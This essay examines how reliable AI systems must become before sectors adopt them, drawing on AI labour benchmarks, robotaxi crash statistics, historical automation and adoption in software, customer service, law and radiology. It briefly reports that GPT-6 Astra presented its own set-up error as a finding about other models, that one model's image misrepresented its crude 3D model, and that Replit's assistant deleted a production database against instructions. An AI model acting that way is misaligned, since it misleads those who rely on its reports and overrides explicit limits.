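A system that improved from 99% to 99.9% would make a tenth as many mistakes, but its measured score would rise by less than one percentage point. Scores would seem to level off at 95% even if the system were still improving quickly. To correct for this, researchers would need to know very precisely how often graders reject good answers.

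More graders would reduce careless errors, but competent managers may disagree about what is good enough. If two managers disagree about one lesson plan in twenty, a success rate of 99.9% has no clear meaning until someone defines the standard more precisely. A calculation with one right answer doesn't have this problem, so researchers may be able to verify high reliability in bookkeeping long before they can in teaching.

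Careless grading probably slowed the measured trend. Across all models, Mertens and colleagues found that the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year when judged by workers who passed every attention check, but by 0.34 when judged by those who failed one. At these rates, adding a nine of reliability (roughly a tenfold cut in failures) would take 5.6 or 6.9 years. The slope of success against task length was almost identical in the two groups, so inattention is unlikely to be the main reason that slope is flat.

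*Rising Tides*, a layperson's blog post on the March version, suggests that workers may have graded answers on long tasks more leniently, and that Prolific users may have guessed that AI wrote the answers and adjusted their standards. The post offers no data for either suggestion, but the first is hard to rule out and would flatten the slope. The workers also graded no human answers, so nobody knows how often they would have rejected a colleague's work.

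### Comparing AI with professionals

Other studies compare AI output with work that people produced. GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, does this for 44 US occupations, and Mertens and colleagues describe it as the closest study to their own. A direct comparison removes the need to imagine an average worker, but it measures how often AI matches or beats a person, not how often its work is usable. An AI report could be slightly worse than the human one and still be fine to send, or better than an unacceptable human report and still not be usable.

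The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI can produce finished products. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's own work. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

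The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%.

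These low scores are hard to compare with the MIT study's 60% because the tests differ in almost every way. The index requires working files, such as 3D models, and sets a higher standard. Its designers also dropped projects whose human work was incomplete or unprofessional. This gives the freelancers a perfect record, which freelancers don't have in practice, so the gap between AI and people looks larger on the index than it would to a client.

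Even with an average of 15.8%, AI could also already be dependable on a few kinds of project. The Center for AI Safety reports that current models finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes but still cannot transcribe music. A client needs to know the success rate for one kind of project, and 240 projects in 23 fields are too few to estimate it well.

The index supports the MIT study on one important point, because success didn't fall on projects that took people longer. If anything, it rose slightly. The evaluators compared each product with a professional's, so generous grading of long tasks is a less likely explanation here. But so many projects failed that the success rate had little room to fall as projects got longer.

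The Center also tried to replace its evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human scores on earlier models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't match its crude 3D model. An evaluator could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents still do poorly. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval is closer to human judgement, but it agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

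If AI judges are too lenient with the newest models, firms that rely on them to test models or check their work may wrongly conclude that the models are reliable enough. Firms that use people instead have to pay for someone who can operate the software and inspect the work.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests AI on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers proposed trying AI on tasks he did regularly and repeating the test as models improved. AI failed all of his tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

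Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, extended the test to five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research. They scored the output against Epoch's requirements for its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A task is ready to automate only when the output meets all of them, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if a person had submitted them.

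The share of requirements met is very different from a success rate. Suppose a task has ten requirements and AI meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much harder than others, but the pattern helps explain why adoption could look sudden. An employer still has to fix most of the output as the score rises from 65% to 90%, but between 90% and 99% the task goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. So steady progress on the parts of a job can produce a jump in the number of finished jobs that need no correction.

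The requirements that an output fails to meet can also be the most important ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too little space for their answers, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Someone who didn't check the set-up could have published a false result, so this mistake might do far more harm than a badly formatted chart, even if both lost the same number of points.

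Epoch has already partly automated one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. That success rate is probably 90% at best, but someone who sees a bad chart can ask for another. Hong and colleagues removed the task from the test for the same reason. Removing the tasks that AI learns to do keeps the average score down, so it could stay near 65% even as Epoch hands more work to AI.

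### Conflicting speeds

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help. In October, doubling the length of a task cut the log-odds of success by about 0.5, close to METR's slope for single models and far steeper than in the MIT data. The type of work also mattered, with agents succeeding on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

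The table converts the results of three of these tests into the same units.

| Test | Period | Change in success rate | Rise in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study, 90-minute tasks | Mid-2024 to late 2025 | 60% to just over 70% | 0.4 |
| OpenAI, 2–4 hour tasks | March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% | 1.8 |
| OpenAI, 4–8 hour tasks | March to October 2026 | 13% to 35% | 2.2 |
| Remote Labor Index | Under eight months to mid-2026 | 2.5% to 15.8% | At least 3 |

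At the MIT study's pace of improvement, AI would meet the reliability requirements of two sectors more than five years apart if those requirements differed by one nine (99% and 99.9%, for example). At the pace of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, the gap would be about 15 months, so sectors with quite different requirements could start using AI at almost the same time.

Part of the difference may come from the dates, since the MIT study's newest model is from August 2025 and the other tests measured progress mostly in 2026. The faster figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI estimated its own agents' success. The Remote Labor Index started from only six successful projects, and its evaluators gave the newer models better software, more resources and a second agent to criticise their work, so some of the gain came from the set-up. The MIT models answered a fixed prompt without tools, so that study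 would miss any progress in using software or correcting mistakes. All the success rates in the table are below 75%, so these tests don't yet show how long it takes to get from 90% to 99%.

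## Self-driving cars and earlier automation

Self-driving cars are the longest public test of how a technology spreads when it must be highly reliable. Companies have been announcing when the cars would arrive since at least 2012. Some have carried members of the public without a driver since 2020, and US regulators require their operators to report crashes.

### Forecasts of an arrival date

Most early forecasts gave one year for driverless cars in general.

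| Forecast | Made in | Due by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars | 2012 | 2017 | Selected Phoenix residents rode with safety drivers in 2017; driverless rides opened to the public there in 2020 |
| Ford: driverless cars in a ride-hailing service | 2016 | 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
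| John Zimmer, Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2016 | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla: over a million robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla's robotaxi service began in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars |

Later forecasts were narrower but still too early. Musk said Tesla would remove the safety monitors from its whole robotaxi fleet by the end of 2025. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* reports that this seems to have happened in Austin in August 2026. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated the growth of Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, and predicted a million rides a week by early 2026, but Waymo reached half that number.

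Brin's forecast was about three years early for Phoenix, but most Americans still can't order a ride in a driverless car. He and the others gave dates without saying which roads they meant, and arrival dates turned out to differ by many years from place to place. The forecasts are also a biased sample. Most came from executives with a product to promote, so they are better evidence of how promoters forecast than of how well a neutral forecaster could have done.

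Under Tesla's latest timeline, customers' own cars may drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the company's robotaxi zones, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US*. Goldman Sachs expects the world's robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 in 2025 to a million in 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*. The fleet would have to multiply by 2.7 every year to reach that size.

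### Waymo, city by city

Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a crash study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Waymo's driverless mileage grew on a different schedule in each city. In Phoenix, it rose from 74,000 miles a year in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, it rose from 70,000 to 13.5 million in two years, and in Los Angeles from 140,000 to 5 million in one.

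Waymo opened three cities in its first five years and twelve in the next year and a half. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* counts ten by March 2026, seven of which had opened within about a year. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, adds Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* counts 15 after Las Vegas. Waymo is also expanding within existing cities, adding nearly 250 square miles across five of them within a week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

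Most of the service is still in the oldest markets. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates for September of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, compared with a little over 50 each in Houston and Orlando and a few dozen in Denver.

Growth in Waymo's rides has slowed. Its weekly rides rose fivefold from 10,000 in May 2023 to 50,000 in May 2024, fivefold again to 250,000 in April 2025, and then doubled to 500,000 in March 2026. Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but Hubbard (2026) notes in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the summer had been sluggish and that the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

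Waymo's cars drove about 51 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of roughly 200 million a year. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 15,000. Six years after its driverless service opened in Phoenix, driverless cars are common in a few districts but still make up very little of the country's driving.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

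Tesla is several years behind Waymo on driverless miles. It launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board, and had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026 and a million by early September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. By the end of September the total was nearly two million. The service covers parts of six metropolitan areas, plus the San Francisco Bay Area, where a safety driver still rides in every car.

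Fleet counts understate the gap between Tesla and Waymo. By mid-November, Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless operation in Texas and Waymo 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* points out that a registered car may not be carrying riders. Engadget also notes that some Tesla rides with an empty driver's seat looked unsupervised but had remote human drivers.

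Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest Chinese service, is closer to Waymo's size. Baidu (2026) reports 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter, or about 246,000 a week. By August, according to Baidu (2026), the service had covered more than 240 million driverless kilometres (about 150 million miles) and spread to 28 cities. Baidu also reports one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometres, or about 0.11 per million miles, but gives no human benchmark for the same streets. These company figures are much harder to check than Waymo's.

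### What the crash data show

Waymo publishes its mileage and the crashes it must report to the federal government. It counts every crash in which anyone is hurt, whoever was at fault. Its benchmark for human drivers comes from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to match the districts where its cars drive most, and assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes.

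| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The overall rate is 82% below the benchmark, or three quarters of a nine. It is based on about 183 crashes, so the 95% confidence interval is fairly narrow, at roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. Because there were so few, the interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Both intervals ignore uncertainty in the human benchmark.

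Two earlier comparisons by Waymo's researchers have passed peer review. The first, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 7.1 million miles. A follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent check, though their paper is still a preprint. They read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is a 68% reduction, and the crash count implies an interval of about 60% to 76%.

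IIHS's results by city differ from Waymo's. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had not yet opened to the public. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The figures differ partly because they count different kinds of crash, and probably also because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive.

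Critics also object that the average human drives an older car. A new car with automatic braking might do much better with anyone at the wheel. Insurance data partly address this objection. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. Waymo says its benchmark is not matched to its own driving by time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae in *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that overall averages can give too little weight to rare situations and traffic jams.

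The data contain little sign of a march of nines since 2023. Kusano and colleagues reported an 85% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, while *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on crash types, gives 80% for the same miles. After 38 times as many miles, the reduction is 82%. Waymo moved into harder areas over that time, which may hide some improvement. But it went from three cities to 15 without a visible tenfold cut in its crash rate, so a rising success rate can't be the main reason it expanded.

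Some of the remaining crashes may be beyond the software's control, because human drivers would still hit even a perfect robotaxi. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

The rarer a failure is, the more miles it takes to show that a car avoids it. If failures happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. So after *N* miles without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*N*.

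The table applies this rule to Waymo's human benchmarks, plus the US average of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Any airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |

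Self-driving cars would have to drive 2.5 billion miles without a death to show that they cause a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers do. That would take about 12 years at Waymo's mid-2026 pace. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched the human rate of the time.

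One failure raises the limit from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, and a second raises it to about 6.3/*N*. At least two people have died in crashes that involved driverless Waymos. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. *Data*, a news article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell and was struck by another car. The Waymos probably did nothing wrong, but the statistics for human drivers include such deaths too. With at least two deaths in 271 million miles, the upper limit is at least 2.3 per 100 million miles, almost twice the national average. Waymo therefore can't yet show that its cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, although its record on serious injuries makes that likely. The national average is also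 a poor benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads.

Tesla's early record proves much less. The company had reported no notable incidents by July 2026, after 380,000 unsupervised miles. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 7.9 failures per million miles, more than twice the human rate of injury crashes in Austin.

Companies can learn from minor crashes sooner than from severe ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor crashes, but that severe crashes required more miles. Using minor crashes to predict deaths assumes that the same improvements prevent both. Major software updates weaken the evidence further, because miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

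The rule also limits how quickly other sectors can confirm that AI has met a high standard of reliability. To check for a failure rate of one in a million, a bank that processes a million payments a day would need three days, while a hospital that performs 1,000 operations of one type a year would need 3,000 years. Even if AI became equally reliable in both on the same day, the hospital would have to wait or rely on evidence from elsewhere.

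### Clearing the bar in one place at a time

Robotaxis could enter service years before cars that can drive anywhere, because operators choose where and when robotaxis run. Engineers call them Level 4 vehicles, which need no driver within specified conditions, such as certain roads and weather.

Suppose a car has one crash per million miles in ordinary conditions and 100 per million in snow and roadworks, which make up 5% of its miles. It averages about six crashes per million miles. If the operator keeps it out of snow and roadworks, the rate falls to one. That is a gain of almost 0.8 of a nine with no change to the software. At two years per nine, the same gain would take about a year and a half of progress.

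Waymo's safety data come from ordinary streets in cities without significant snow. Waymo later added freeways, but paused that service in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites. Tesla's robotaxis mainly use slower routes and mostly avoid highways. When Tesla passed a million miles, its robotaxis ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m.

How safe a self-driving car must be to outperform people also depends on how often local drivers crash. A system with three injury crashes per million miles would beat Waymo's human benchmark in San Francisco, Austin and Atlanta, but not in Phoenix or Los Angeles, where people crash less often. So a city where it is easy for a robotaxi to drive may also be one where it is hard to outperform people. Waymo still started in Phoenix, which has wide roads, dry weather and a welcoming state government.

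Remote help further reduces how reliable a car must be before it can be deployed, because the car can stop and request help when its software is uncertain. If each car needs two minutes of help every 400 minutes, one person could in theory serve 200 cars. According to City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It*, Chinese operators cut labour costs by replacing the safety operator in each car with remote monitoring. But one person cannot serve that many cars when many of them stop at the same time. On 1 April 2026, according to CMC Markets' *BIDU, PONY and WRD*, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan with passengers trapped inside.

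Offices can restrict AI in much the same way. A law firm could use it for standard leases long before using it for unusual mergers, so each sector would adopt AI in many small steps instead of on one date.

### How one accident can reverse adoption

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides at all hours in San Francisco. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

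The accident was only one of the causes. California's regulator also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, and Cruise's safety record was already poor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed significantly more often than human ride-hailing drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often.

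Waymo kept operating in the same city. A serious accident can therefore remove one company without closing the market, if regulators can tell the companies apart. That might be harder if many firms used the same AI model. Uber's test programme also ended after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Adoption in work like this can fall as well as rise, which the earlier formula for total adoption doesn't allow.

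### Telephone exchanges, lifts and autopilots

Older machines took even longer to replace people. The dates below are approximate, because "reliable enough" depends on the setting.

| Machine | Invention | Reliable enough | General use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic telephone exchange | 1891 patent | 1890s in small towns, about 1919 for AT&T | Over half of the US network by 1940, all of AT&T by 1978 |
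| Driverless lift | 1890s | 1890s in houses, 1950 in busy offices | 1950s to 1970s |
| Aircraft autopilot | 1914 demonstration | 1930s for cruising, 1965 for landing with passengers | Standard for cruising by mid-century; airliners still carry two pilots |

Feigenbaum and Gross studied why AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, took so long to replace its operators. The main obstacle was that operators' work was tied to almost every other part of the business. Automatic switching needed telephones with dials, new numbers, and customers who would place their own calls. AT&T began only after it had adapted both the company and the machines. Even then, automation was profitable only in large markets, and it spread to smaller ones as costs fell or those markets grew.

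Each telephone exchange changed over on a set date, so a town's operators could lose most of their work almost overnight. Nationally, hundreds of these local changeovers were spread over about 60 years, so adoption rose smoothly. Reliability explains little of the differences in timing, since equipment that worked in one city would have worked in many others.

Lifts show more clearly that the standard for deployment can depend on the setting. Early push-button lifts could handle one call at a time, which was enough for a house but not for a crowded office tower. Busy buildings needed controls that could coordinate several driverless lifts. Otis, the lift manufacturer, installed such a system in a Dallas office building in 1950.

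Passengers' distrust also delayed adoption. NPR's 2015 report *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* describes people who walked into an elevator without an operator and walked straight out. Manufacturers added emergency phones, stop buttons and recorded voices to reassure passengers. A strike by New York operators in 1945 gave building owners a strong reason to do without operators. But owners had to replace equipment that could last for decades, so even a good driverless system took years to spread.

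Aviation has the longest gap between automation doing most of a job and being allowed to do all of it. In 1914, Lawrence Sperry flew past judges near Paris with his hands in the air while a gyroscope kept his plane level. Autopilots later took over most of the cruise, and a British airliner landed automatically with passengers on board in 1965. In separate small waves, better instruments and automation replaced the radio operator, the navigator and, from the 1980s, the flight engineer, but two pilots remained.

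The European Union Aviation Safety Agency recently considered whether one of an airliner's two pilots could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In a 2025 review, it concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show this to be as safe as flying with two. The lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, nobody would be there to catch mistakes, and a colleague woken in an emergency would need time to become fully alert. An autopilot can do the routine flying, but the remaining pilot's job consists largely of handling rare events, and aviation's safety standards for those are extremely high.

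### S-curves with different starting dates

Economists have found the same pattern for technologies that replaced other products or machines. In a 1957 study of hybrid corn, Zvi Griliches fitted an S-curve to each American state's adoption:

share of corn planted with hybrid seed = *K* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

*K* is the ceiling, *b* is the speed of adoption and *a* sets the starting date. Adoption by farmers in Iowa rose from about 10% to 90% in four years during the 1930s. Farmers in Alabama started roughly a decade later and took longer.

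Griliches explained the different adoption dates mostly by profit. He called hybrid corn the "invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to develop suitable seed for each region. Seed companies went first to the places where they expected to earn most, so Alabama's farmers started later partly because suitable seed reached them later. How quickly and how widely farmers then adopted hybrid corn depended on how much they gained by switching.

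General AI models may resemble hybrid corn in that the final work of adapting them to each field of work will probably start with the most profitable uses.

If two regions of equal size each take four years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, their waves stay distinct only if they start more than about 2.4 years apart. Iowa and Alabama started much further apart than that, but other states started in between, so the national curve looked smooth.

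In a 1990 study of electric motors, Paul David explained why even a useful machine may bring little benefit at first. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1919, and productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s.

Factories had been built around a central steam engine that turned long shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the building around the flow of work. Owners were reluctant to abandon buildings that still worked, so new industries often changed first.

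### Does software spread faster than machinery?

The delays in these examples would be a poor guide to AI if they came from making and installing equipment, because AI is mostly software. A developer can send an improvement to millions of users overnight without building a new exchange in every town.

Tesla could send new software to millions of cars already on the road, but it began unsupervised driving with a small fleet in parts of a few cities. That fleet had only about 50 cars in Austin in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). This suggests that distribution was not the main constraint. Hardware was a constraint for some owners, because Tesla has told those with an older computer that it can't support unsupervised driving. For the rest, Tesla still had to make the software reliable enough and was not yet willing to let it drive everywhere.

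Waymo is better evidence for the objection. What it learned in its first cities carried over to later ones, and the gaps between openings shrank from years to weeks. Patel predicted this when he said that adapting a language model is like moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Waymo also has to buy cars and build depots, which an AI model for office work wouldn't need.

Software therefore removes only some causes of delay. A new model can reach every office on the day it is released, so the years that AT&T spent replacing equipment would mostly disappear. Companies would still have to redesign jobs, which slowed both AT&T and the electrification of factories, and they would still have to prove that failures are rare. Adoption could be very quick where a person checks the output and little else has to change, as the early use of chatbots suggests. Where AI has to work alone in a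 system built around people, the earlier delays are probably a better guide, though it is hard to justify an upper limit on them from so few cases.

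## Where AI is already deployed, and in what order

If the reliability each task requires determines the order of adoption, AI should first work unsupervised on tasks where mistakes do little harm, and first assist people on tasks where they can easily check its output. Most surveys don't distinguish these two kinds of use, so they count a law firm whose staff check every AI draft the same as a shop whose chatbot issues refunds by itself.

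### Software

Most mistakes in new code do little harm, because developers save their work in small batches called commits and can undo any of them. Automated tests catch some errors within minutes, and a second developer often reads a change before it joins the main project. Supervised AI spread early in software, as one would expect given these safeguards. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that US developers publish on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

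Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished versions.

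The likely reason is that people still do the later stages, such as reviewing code and managing releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up for very little of the other. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, finished output is

*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *C* is the amount of code and *H* is human effort. If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Even the agents that work alone produce changes that a person has to review before merging them. If those changes were reliable enough to merge unread, one of the human limits would disappear, though people would still have to decide what to build.

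In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, which could be a large omission. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI.

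The bar is much higher for changes to a live system. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Software work therefore includes both low-bar and high-bar tasks, and we can infer little about the high-bar tasks from a high rate of AI use among programmers.

### Customer service

A wrong answer to a customer usually costs a refund or a lost sale, and a chatbot can pass difficult cases to a person. Suppose a conversation costs $6 with a person and $1 with a bot, and the bot hands over every case it can't solve. Trying the bot first saves money if it resolves more than one in six conversations. A company could let a bot answer customers alone at a success rate far below 90%, provided its wrong answers are cheap or rare.

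Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, reported in late 2025 that Fin resolved about two thirds of conversations on average. Intercom also counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, so the figure can include customers who gave up. If one in ten of the "resolved" customers had given up, the true success rate would be about 60%.

Some companies have tried to replace too much human work with AI, then reversed at least part of the change. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of customer chats, the work of 700 people. In 2025, its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, though it kept the assistant. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 job cuts that it had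 linked to a new voice bot, after the staff union said that calls were increasing.

These companies seem to have learned how reliable their systems needed to be by deploying them. Companies can afford to do that when a mistake costs a few dollars, which may explain why customer service moved to unsupervised AI so early. It goes badly when the errors are more serious, as when a New York City chatbot, another of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, gave businesses illegal advice.

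Chatbots are still uncommon across the economy. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 28% of businesses that used AI had virtual agents or chatbots, or about 5% of all businesses. Among AI users with at least 100 employees, the share was 51%. The survey didn't measure how many conversations the bots completed without human help.

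### Law

A false citation in a court filing can bring a fine and damage the client's case, but a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists in about a minute. Checking whether the cited case supports the argument takes longer. Lawyers will therefore probably adopt supervised AI early and unsupervised AI late.

Lawyers started using AI early, when its error rates were too high for unsupervised work. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale reported 2024 tests of legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Current tools may well do better.

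Some lawyers skipped this check. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In 2025, a judge in Alabama decided that fines weren't deterring anyone and disqualified three lawyers from a case because of made-up citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of such incidents, which listed more than 500 before the end of 2025.

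We can't calculate a failure rate from the incidents, because nobody counts the AI-assisted filings whose citations were correct. But the incidents show that an easy check adds reliability only if someone does it. If a firm assumed its lawyers caught 99% of false citations when they read none of them, it would accept an AI error rate about 100 times too high.

Many of the filings in Charlotin's database came from people without a lawyer, who were in effect using AI unsupervised. The break-even formula compares AI with a paid professional, but these people would otherwise have written the filing themselves, so even an unreliable system might have looked like an improvement. US lawyers have less freedom to do this because the federal rules make whoever signs a filing responsible for it, so a person stays in the process however accurate the software becomes.

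### Radiology

By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Roughly three quarters of them were for radiology, despite two reasons to expect the field to adopt AI late. A missed tumour can be fatal, and a radiologist who checks an AI reading properly has to look at the scan again, which saves little time.

Nearly all of these devices assist a doctor, for example by moving urgent scans to the front of the queue, and hospitals do not always adopt them once they are authorised. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a finding that only 17% of hospitals that performed the relevant type of scan had adopted one such tool. Hospitals have also needed more radiologists. US training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop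 training radiologists.

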